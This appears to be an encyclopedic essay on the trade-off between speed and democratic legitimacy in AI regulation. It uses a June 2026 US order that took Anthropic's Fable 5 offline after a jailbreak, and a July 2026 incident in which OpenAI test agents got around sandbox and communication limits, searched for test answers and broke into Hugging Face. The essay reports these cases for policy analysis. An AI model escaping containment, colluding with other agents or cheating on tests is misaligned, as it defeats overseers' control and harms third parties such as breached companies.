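# Speed and Democratic Legitimacy in Urgent AI Governance

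## What legitimacy and speed mean in AI policy

The pace at which democratic governments regulate artificial intelligence affects whether the public accepts the result. Speed here refers to how long a government takes to put a binding rule in force after noticing a danger. A US cabinet secretary can restrict an AI model by sending its developer a letter, while the European Union needed more than three years to pass its AI Act, according to *The closing window for AI governance*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations. A decision is legitimate when people have reason to accept it as binding even if they disagree with it. Scholars and officials dispute how much legitimacy a government should give up to gain time. The dispute intensified between 2023 and 2026, when frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, were improving faster than legislatures could write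 rules for them.

Suppose an official believes, on good but inconclusive evidence, that a company will finish a dangerous model within months (forecasts of such dates differ widely). She can sign an order today, but nobody outside her office will have examined her evidence, and her successor may cancel the order. She can instead ask the legislature for a law, which would have hearings and votes behind it but would take two years. By then, the model would have been in use for more than a year.

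*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early can entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) traces the problem to the Collingridge dilemma of 1980: a government can still steer a technology in its early stages but does not know what the technology will do, and by the time the effects are clear, change is expensive. So the two years that the official would spend on a law have some value, because she would learn something in that time.

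### Input, output and throughput

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, defines legitimacy by its function. Citizens who regard a government as legitimate feel obliged to follow its rules even when a rule hurts their interests and they could break it at little risk. Without that belief, he argues, a government either is ineffective or becomes a police state. The need for legitimacy therefore grows with what a measure takes away, so an order that removes a product from millions of paying users needs far more of it than a technical standard for labelling AI-generated images.

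Scharpf finds two sources of this belief in modern democracies. One is input legitimacy, which comes from participation. People accept a decision because the process responds to what they want. The AI Act has some input legitimacy because the directly elected European Parliament and the member state governments both had to agree to it, though Scharpf considers arguments based on participation weak at the European level.

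A decision has output legitimacy when people accept it because it solves a problem they share. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reports that on 26 June 2026 the US government let the AI company Anthropic supply Mythos 5, a model able to find unknown flaws in software, to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Voters took no part in choosing these organisations. The argument for accepting the choice is that defenders should have the tool before attackers do, and it depends on whether the infrastructure becomes safer.

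The political scientist Vivien Schmidt's 2013 article *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* added throughput legitimacy, which depends on what happens between the public's demands and the final policy. She judges it by whether the process works, officials answer for their decisions, outsiders can see what is going on, and affected groups get a hearing. The letter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic on 12 June 2026 was an AI measure with little throughput legitimacy. He required a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or its sister model Fable 5. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, he threatened criminal and civil penalties, set no end date and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

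Good results can make up for thin participation, and broad participation can make up for middling results. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, hold that a good procedure cannot replace either one, while a bad procedure casts doubt on both. An official who signs an order today gives up most of the input legitimacy that a law would bring, and she will not know for months whether the results make up for it. But she could publish her reasons and name someone to review the order in days rather than years, so throughput legitimacy is the easiest kind for her to gain when her evidence is not secret.

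Even excellent results may not be enough for legitimacy. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that a perfectly benevolent AI system that exercises authority over people could still face a full legitimacy crisis. He attributes this to opacity, which stops people from forming justified beliefs about the system, and to private companies wielding public authority that nobody recognisably gave them.

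### Legality, popularity and durability

A measure can be lawful, popular with voters, or long-lasting and still lack legitimacy, though officials often defend measures on these grounds.

A measure is legal if the official had the authority and followed the required steps. Export controls require few steps, because the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) section exempts export-control functions, with narrow exceptions, from the general rules on public notice, hearings and judicial review that bind most agencies. Lutnick could therefore leave out nearly everything Schmidt asks for without breaking those rules. Whether he had the authority is a separate question. Mondaq describes both Commerce's claim of jurisdiction over an AI model and its treatment of access to a model as an export as novel. In 1991, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises on agency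 procedure, concluded that the same exemption in an earlier export law was unnecessary and that Congress should repeal it.

An action can also be legitimate without being legal, but that legitimacy is unstable. Suppose the official takes a model offline without statutory authority, publishes her evidence, and persuades even the company that she was right. A court could still void the order. Schmidt and Wood treat legality as one of the requirements for good procedure, so an official who breaks the law usually damages her legitimacy. Theorists of emergency rule disagree about when a crisis excuses breaking the law.

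On Scharpf's definition, a measure's legitimacy shows in how people who dislike it behave, whereas its popularity is the number of people who like it. An official cannot tell from a poll majority for shutting down a model whether the developer, its customers and the outvoted minority will comply. A developer who thinks the AI Act is misguided but obeys it without waiting for an inspector is better evidence of legitimacy.

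Durability is how long a measure stays in force and is obeyed, including after a change of government. The June letter had little durability. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce itself lifted the restrictions on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them. Scharpf gives the European Court of Justice's interpretations of the EU treaties as an example of very high durability. Reversing one politically requires every member government to agree to a treaty amendment and every national parliament to ratify it, so an interpretation can survive long after most Europeans have turned against it. Durability also preserves mistakes. The Centre for Future Generations wants faster AI rules, yet it warns that the AI Act may be premature and will be hard to amend. A short life is not a defect in a measure with a sunset clause,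 which ends the measure on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

Some researchers now grade legitimacy and accountability separately. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) uses a four-step scale for legitimacy. The top grade goes to arrangements that a legislature authorised after deliberation and that officials justify in public on grounds that people with different outlooks could accept. "Strained" arrangements have large gaps, such as a contested democratic basis or reasons that outsiders cannot examine. The June letter could fairly be described this way. Accountability has its own scale, based on whether those in charge must supply information, debate it and face consequences. A regulator with statutory authority can still score badly on accountability if it knows only what companies choose to report.

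### The instruments, from a letter to a treaty

The official has several options besides an order or a law. The table lists the main ones in US federal practice, from fastest to slowest.

| Instrument and usual time | Who decides | Who must be heard | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency letter (hours or days) | A department head or bureau | For export controls, nobody | The agency; the president, by instructing it; Congress, by statute; a court, on narrow grounds |
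| Executive order (days or weeks) | The president | Nobody outside the executive branch | Any later president alone; Congress, by statute; a court, if the order exceeds the president's powers |
| Emergency declaration (days, plus time to use the powers it opens) | The president, under the National Emergencies Act | Nobody beforehand; the president must notify Congress | The president; Congress, by a resolution the president can veto; a court, on limited grounds; it also lapses after a year without renewal |
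| Fast-tracked statute (days to months) | Both chambers of Congress and the president | The members who vote; leaders can skip hearings | Congress, by a later statute; a court, on constitutional grounds |
| Ordinary statute (often years) | Both chambers of Congress and the president | By custom, witnesses at committee hearings; the Constitution requires none | Congress, by a later statute; a court, on constitutional grounds |
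| Treaty (years) | The president with two-thirds of the senators present, and the other countries | The Senate, and whoever ratifies abroad | The parties jointly; often one party, by withdrawing |

Every additional body that must agree to a decision slows the decision and adds protection against the abuse of power. Scharpf states as a general rule that such safeguards create veto positions, and that more veto players mean less capacity to act. He contrasts Britain, whose constitution puts few obstacles in a government's way, with Germany, where many vetoes have made reform very difficult.

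The fast instruments depend on legislation, which is slow. An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot by itself create a new duty for a private company. Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, for example, tells agencies to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the order imposes no obligations on private parties and that only Congress can change the definition of AI in existing statutes. Lutnick's letter did bind a company, because he relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in 2018. Our official also needs a statute to act under, and her claim to democratic authority weakens the further she stretches the words that legislators debated.

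A treaty can take longer to adopt than a statute and still be easier to undo. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a vote in Congress. Repealing an ordinary statute would have required a vote of both chambers.

### Deliberating, acting, and preparing to act

People who want the official to wait claim that deliberation finds errors and secures compliance. The June letter gives some support to the first claim. Lutnick aimed it at foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not separate them from other users at short notice, Mondaq reports, so it disabled both models for everybody. If officials had not foreseen this, they would have learned it by talking to the company first. On this view, public argument also restrains the powerful, because nobody can openly defend a rule by saying it benefits their own firm. The second claim follows from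 Scharpf's account of obedience. A government cannot watch every data centre, so it relies on engineers and managers who follow a rule because they think it was made fairly.

Zielonka (2023), in *The challenge of instant democracy*, describes what happens when governments skip this work. He writes that Europe has for several years made policy in a rush, largely by decree, and that the European Commission's president apparently negotiated over COVID-19 vaccines on WhatsApp and usually deleted the messages. He argues that leaders under constant time pressure fall back on ideology and treat dissent as disloyalty. His essay contains no measurements. Defenders of deliberation also tend to overlook that real legislatures may not deliberate much. Scharpf himself remarks that election campaigns are a poor setting for seeking the truth, and that competition for office can distort the policies parties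 would otherwise pursue.

The argument for signing today is that a perfect law passed too late protects nobody. Michael Ryan, who directed the World Health Organization's emergency work, drew that lesson from Ebola, saying at a March 2020 briefing that "speed trumps perfection" (World Economic Forum, *Don't let this fire burn*, 2020). Delay may do even more harm with AI. The Centre for Future Generations cites estimates that the computing power used in training grows four- to fivefold each year while algorithms become about three times more efficient. Together, these amount to a twelve- to fifteenfold gain a year, or 144- to 225-fold over the official's two years. Danger need not grow as fast as these inputs, and the trend may not hold, but legislators who begin drafting now would be writing for systems quite unlike the ones they have seen.

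Advocates of speed can also appeal to legitimacy, because waiting risks it too. *Governing in Europe* (Scharpf 1999) ties the democratic legitimacy of national governments to their capacity to solve problems, and holds that it weakens as that capacity does. A government that held exemplary hearings while a foreseeable disaster approached would lose this "output legitimacy", and citizens would have little reason to give it credit for the hearings.

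It is doubtful how far Ryan's maxim applies to AI. Health officials facing a virus know roughly how to respond, by interrupting transmission, but there is no agreed equivalent for a frontier model. Zielonka observes that the wrong medicine given in a hurry does not cure the patient. Experts are also unsure about the slow route. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey on European AI governance, found that 34 per cent of respondents thought the AI Act's risk-based approach was likely to prove future-proof, 24 per cent thought it unlikely, and 43 per cent were neutral. One respondent rejected the idea that law chases technology, arguing that regulation sets the values to which new technologies must conform and need not lag.

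Much depends on which mistake the official could reverse. She can withdraw an unnecessary order, though it will have done the company some harm and made her next warning less credible. If the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) leak, nothing she does afterward can undo it.

A third group denies that the official must choose between speed and scrutiny. In *The 30-Day problem*, written while she was a public policy student at Oxford, Lorna Enow calls the choice a false binary. She proposes that elected representatives set broad limits and let standing expert bodies make fast technical decisions within them, subject to audit and review. Temporary rules would test what should become permanent. Zielonka would likewise have governments sort decisions in advance into those that need slow public input and those that officials can handle quickly. For the official, this would mean a statute,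 already in force, that lets a technical agency suspend a model for sixty days if it fails specified tests, and requires the agency to publish its reasons and defend them in court. The official could then act within hours, using authority the legislature had already approved.

The proposal is attractive, but the evidence for it is still thin. Enow's leading example is a January 2026 Pentagon directive requiring the military to deploy new AI models within 30 days of their public release. This shows a democracy adopting AI quickly, but restraining AI quickly may be harder. Advance authority also works best for dangers that legislators can describe, and the 2018 export law became contentious when Lutnick applied it to something as new as access to a chatbot. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) goes further and suggests AI agents that would use structured models of citizens' values to represent them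 and negotiate with companies' AI systems in real time. It leaves open how such agents could stay democratically legitimate while working too fast for any human to oversee them.

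## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, he used powers that Congress had approved eight years earlier and that let him act within hours. But Congress had never decided when officials may withdraw an AI model from the public, what they must prove first, or how a company can object, so the Commerce Department had to improvise. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

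### From launch to shutdown and back

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone, with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block apparent requests for help with hacking. The public's protection from Mythos-level hacking capabilities depended largely on these classifiers.

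Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 to get past its filters, and Amazon told Anthropic. Two unnamed people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding on 11 June, during a White House call about something else, and then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), disputes that this led to the order. He told a House hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reports. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns.

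On Friday 12 June, officials told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A person familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the demand came without warning and that Commerce gave the company ninety minutes. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that officials had asked for a fix or a withdrawal and that "Dario refused", referring to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (New Kerala, 2026). An unnamed White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of begging. These accounts may be compatible, since a day of calls could have ended in a ninety-minute ultimatum, but each comes from one side of the dispute.

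The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By 10 pm the company had taken both models offline worldwide.

Opposition grew over the next two weeks. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reports that more than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals signed an open letter, dated 14 June, asking for the controls to end. Anthropic sent senior engineers to Washington, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick the twelve questions in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company and Anthropic customer, sued the government on 23 June.

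Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and kept the controls on Fable 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained available only to approved organisations.

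### The is-informed letter and its legal grounds

Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", a confidential notice in which BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately.

BIS has used these letters fairly regularly, mostly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that Nvidia received some in 2025. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says such letters often precede broader, public restrictions, and calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. The letters usually concern certain goods and buyers, but this one covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

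The order also went through less internal review than a routine export licence application, which the State, Defense and Energy departments examine. Kessler told the House that an is-informed letter does not need those departments' sign-off and that this one had no interagency review. An application to let one foreign engineer use Fable 5, which the order made necessary, could therefore have received more scrutiny than the order itself.

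Mondaq sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The four House members pointed out that the same section requires an interagency process and public notice before Commerce identifies such a technology. They asked whether the department had bypassed these requirements and, if so, on what basis. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick also applied it to Canadians and Danes, and did not say which military-intelligence uses he meant.

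Both grounds also rest on the assumption that something was exported, which was the most novel part of the order. People use Fable 5 by sending prompts and receiving answers over the internet, while the model's weights stay on the provider's servers. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, but BIS has usually taken "release" to mean handing over the technology itself. In 2016 it wrote that potential access alone is not a release. Three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treat remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

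Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects Commerce to reply by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If access lets a foreign laboratory copy the model's abilities, access starts to look like a transfer. The essay objects by analogy with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly cannot. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to source code, so the mere possibility of extraction has not previously been enough to make access an export.

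Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers another theory, that the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberattack tool might qualify. This theory avoids the argument over release, because users do receive answers. It would justify blocking dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign use would require proof that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block them.

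Rozenshtein calls the order's legal framework plausible on its face, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Most published analysis leans toward Bullock's view, but the government could still have won, because courts give it leeway on national security (Forecast International, *Echoes of Export Control Past*, 2026). Commentators had also predicted a quick defeat for the Pentagon's earlier decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", but that label was still in force in June. Legion LegalTech dropped its suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. The suit therefore produced no ruling on Commerce's legal theory, and the department can use that theory again.

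### Two accounts of the danger

According to the administration, the jailbreak gave ordinary consumers access to a cyberweapon. Sacks said that Anthropic had itself promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon in need of regulation, and that he found it hard to understand how the company could now say a bypass of its safeguards was not serious. He added that both the government and the "trusted partner" who reported the flaw considered it serious.

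Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested on the exploit reproduced it, including the lightweight Claude Haiku 4.5. The company attributes the episode to a deliberate safety margin. Its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, so a narrow bypass may let through only requests that would have been safe to allow.

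These tests are the most specific evidence either side has published, but Anthropic, which ran them, had a great deal to lose because it was valued at $965 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public. Its account also became less favorable to the company over time. Its statement of 12 June mentioned only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and the exploit code appeared in its post of 30 June. In that post, Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This finding would be awkward for Lutnick if CAISI had published it. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* relays reports that officials had told CAISI to stop making its evaluations public.

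Anthropic had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, told the Wall Street Journal that this kind of information is far more valuable to defenders than to attackers, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two tests for restricting a model. Under an incremental-risk test, officials ask whether the model lets an adversary do something that other tools do not. Under a capability test, a dangerous ability is enough to justify restricting the model, even if other tools have it too. Anthropic's results matter a great deal under the incremental-risk test but hardly at all under the capability test. The government never said publicly which test it was applying.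 If it was the capability test, officials would have to explain why they did not restrict GPT-5.5.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. According to Herrera and Nolan's summary, The Washington Post reported that Anthropic had given Mythos access to a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Other outlets identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. Hoefer says a related claim, that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, rests on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised it. Fear of Chinese access would fit the military-intelligence regulation much better than a jailbreak does, and if that was the real concern, the public spent two weeks debating the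 wrong issue.

The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let it use the models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. This doesn't prove that Lutnick acted out of spite, but he had given no reasons that could have dispelled the suspicion.

### Speed, reasons and terms

As an emergency measure, the order was very fast. If the account of Jassy's call is right, the letter came a little over a day after the government first heard of the problem, and the models were offline less than five hours later.

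It did much worse on explanation. The fullest official account in the first days came from Sacks, an adviser, on social media. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg obtained and published it on 16 June. Kessler testified in July, after the controls had ended, and when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he referred them to CAISI.

Anthropic had ninety minutes' notice of the order, or perhaps a few hours, and its customers had none. The company was able to plead its case to the department that issued the order. Legion LegalTech went to court, but the controls ended a week after it filed, before any judge had ruled.

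The order was also badly aimed. If Anthropic's tests are right, it affected too many people and restricted too little. It cut off American defenders who were using Mythos 5 to repair software, and Axios reports that allied governments lost cyber capabilities. On Rozenshtein's reading, a control on the weights alone would have reached Anthropic's own foreign researchers, some of whom might have been needed to fix the flaw. Meanwhile, people could still use GPT-5.5 to find vulnerabilities.

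The terms on which the order ended are only partly public. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick lists Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks proactively, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company failed to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing them and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal, and that the specific terms remain undisclosed. The firm had represented Legion LegalTech, so it is not neutral. Anthropic published a longer list of commitments, including early government access to new models and computing power for government research. Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests,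 according to Bove (2026). Outsiders cannot tell from these statements what would count as a breach, or whether Anthropic made concessions that had little to do with the jailbreak.

### Acting first and the rule of law

The best argument for the order is that a government cannot take back a dangerous capability once it has spread. Hoefer, who does not endorse the order, thinks critics underrate this point. A foreign laboratory that has distilled a model keeps its copy, whereas a mistaken order can end, as this one did after eighteen days.

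The information officials had on 12 June also counts in their favour. The warning came from a company that had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little to gain from embarrassing it. Anthropic itself had said repeatedly that the unrestricted version of the model was too dangerous for the general public. Finding out whether other models could do the same takes expert testing, and Hoefer doubts that the agencies have the technical capacity to make such judgments about frontier models. Officials could not safely publish the details of a bypass that still worked. The order also led Anthropic to train a new classifier, which the company says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

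This is a good argument for what Lutnick did on the evening of 12 June, but a much weaker one for how officials handled the seventeen days that followed. Taking Fable 5 offline had stopped the danger from the jailbreak, so officials could have used the time to publish a general statement of reasons, run the comparison with other models and tell Congress what they had found. The repair may also have done little good. Anthropic maintains that the technique only exposed routine defensive work, and the new classifier interrupts more harmless coding requests than the old one did.

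Critics worry more about what other companies learned from the episode than about Fable 5 itself. Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary pre-release reviews and disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next laboratory come forward. Kessler answered that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any company that stayed out of the voluntary process, and that the industry now knew this. HSF Kramer asks how voluntary the reviews can be after that. The government got the effect of a licensing system without a vote on one. After a government request, OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers, and it called the reviews it had been through unsustainable.

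Hoefer describes how officials act case by case because events move faster than rulemaking. The cases accumulate until companies treat them as a rule that nobody drafted or debated. Because each case is private, companies must guess at the rule, and a favoured company may get a different rule. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that major policy increasingly arrives in private letters to individual firms. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of funding more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

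Most of these critics accept that the government should have some power over frontier models. Anthropic said on the day of the shutdown that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had called for such a power in an essay earlier that month, with protections against political favouritism. The company also obeyed an order it thought wrong, but this does not show the acceptance that Scharpf calls legitimacy. His test is whether people comply when they could disobey at little risk, and Lutnick had threatened criminal penalties.

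### The Atlantic Council's reforms

The most concrete proposal for avoiding a repeat comes from an essay for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Under the proposal, Commerce would publish the criteria for restricting a model already in use, and Congress would then write them into law. The criteria would cover which capabilities trigger a review, how severe a flaw must be to count as an emergency, how much notice a company gets, and how it can appeal an order or have it narrowed. CAISI would assess the danger, and BIS could impose restrictions only on the basis of a written CAISI finding.

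In an emergency, the executive branch would need a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before it could order a company to suspend public access. The commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers would receive the finding within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The essay takes these requirements from existing practice under sanctions and foreign-investment law.

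If this had been law in June, the committees would have had the government's reasons by the evening of Sunday 14 June. Instead, four members of the House were still asking for them on 18 June. Anthropic could have argued from a published standard, and a court could have applied it. The thirty-day limit would not have shortened the shutdown, because the controls ended before it would have expired on 12 July. But it might have changed the bargaining, because a company that knows when an order will lapse has less reason to accept whatever terms would end it sooner.

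Requiring a finding of ongoing harm would have changed the most, and perhaps too much. Officials disclosed no actual harm from the jailbreak, and Anthropic said it knew of none. CAISI, if Anthropic reports its view correctly, thought the original safeguards were strong. Lutnick probably could not have issued the order. Those who think it was an overreaction will count that as a success, but the same rule would also stop an official who has good evidence of a catastrophe that has not started yet, which is when acting first is most valuable. Requiring a finding of serious and imminent risk would still make officials give written reasons, but would let them act before the harm begins.

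CAISI would also need to be able to produce a finding in an evening, and the essay concedes that CAISI is short of money and has no confirmed director. The essay also says that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if disclosures can lead to a shutdown, so its thresholds for review would not depend on what companies volunteer.

Commerce could publish criteria quickly, but a later secretary could withdraw them just as quickly, so the essay calls on Congress to legislate. Some members have proposed explicit shutdown powers. The essay acknowledges that even a statute cannot stop a future administration from acting differently, and the June order illustrates the problem. Lutnick claimed to be applying the 2018 act, but the act did not define what counts as exporting a model that never leaves its server, so he supplied a definition himself.

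## Theories of emergency government, tested on the July 2026 Hugging Face attack

When Lutnick forced Fable 5 offline, he could at least cite a statute. A month later, AI agents broke into Hugging Face without any human telling them to, and no statute plainly allowed the government to make AI companies stop training more such agents. Theorists of emergency government disagree about what a leader may do in an emergency without clear statutory authority. Most of them had wars, uprisings or terrorism in mind, so the attack helps test whether their answers apply to AI.

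### The attack and who knew about it

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models worked as agents, carrying out long series of actions on their own, and OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards to see what they could do. It had also tried to cut them off from the internet and one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions, shared what they found, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release.

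Fortune (2026) reports that the agents searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, and that OpenAI had denied that the models had any malicious intent. Many agents were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and they rarely gave up. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data.

Hugging Face cut off the attackers' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's summary of its report. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July and said it had told law enforcement. It knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its investigators connected it to the attack on 20 July, and OpenAI announced this the next day. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* counts five days between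 the two announcements. During those five days, officials could have known that an AI system had attacked a company, but not whose system it was.

In late May, before the attack, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp what this meant, and OpenAI resumed testing after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI has since called the attack a "warning shot" and delayed some of its own training.

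### A sixty-day halt under US law

Suppose that on 21 July a president orders every American company to stop training frontier models for sixty days. May she do that?

The order would be poorly targeted. OpenAI was testing the agents when they attacked, so a ban on training would not have stopped them. It might help prevent a repeat, because OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. An industry-wide halt made most sense before OpenAI came forward on 21 July, because no other order was sure to reach the company responsible. After that, the president would need a separate reason to stop OpenAI's competitors. She could cite OpenAI's warning that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable abilities.

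American lawyers usually approach such questions through *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion sorts presidential actions into three categories. A president has the most authority when Congress has approved the action and the least when defying Congress. The middle category is "a zone of twilight", where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. In that zone, according to the text in Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the result is likely to depend on "the imperatives of events" more than on abstract legal theory. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *Supreme Court Opinions October Term 1951* notes that Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest category. Five years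 earlier, Congress had considered giving presidents such a power and decided against it.

Congress has passed no law on halting AI training, so the hypothetical president would have to rely on an older one, most likely the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. After declaring a national emergency, a president can use it to prohibit the use of property in which any foreign country or citizen has an interest. Foreign investors own stakes in leading AI companies, so government lawyers could argue that a training run uses such property. But the Congressional Research Service (2026) points out that the act also requires a threat with its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States". The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI's research systems. The president could say that the real threat was foreign theft of American models, but stopping American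 companies from training new ones would be an odd response to that threat.

A recent ruling makes the outcome harder to predict. Trump had used IEEPA to put tariffs on imports from every trading partner. On 20 February 2026, the US Supreme Court held six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act does not authorise tariffs. The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) calls the holding narrow but significant, and a narrow holding would help a president who wanted to halt training. The majority reasoned that tariffs raise revenue and that none of the powers listed in the act does so. A halt would raise no revenue, and the listed powers include the power to "prohibit".

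Chief Justice Roberts also made a broader argument that would hurt her. He wrote that a president who claims a power of vast economic and political significance needs clear permission from Congress, even under an emergency statute. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. The three other justices in the majority thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough, so a company challenging the halt could not count on five votes for Roberts's view.

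If IEEPA did not cover the halt, the companies would argue that Congress, by limiting the act to foreign threats, had refused the president this power over domestic ones, which would put the order in Jackson's weakest category. The government would answer that Congress had never considered AI, which would put the order in the twilight zone. A shutdown statute such as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would put an order made under it in the strongest category. If Congress voted the bill down, a president who ordered a halt anyway would be in much the same position as Truman.

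The companies might also win too late. The Supreme Court ruled on the tariffs more than ten months after Trump announced the broadest of them. Unless a lower court acted quickly, a sixty-day halt would end long before any final judgment.

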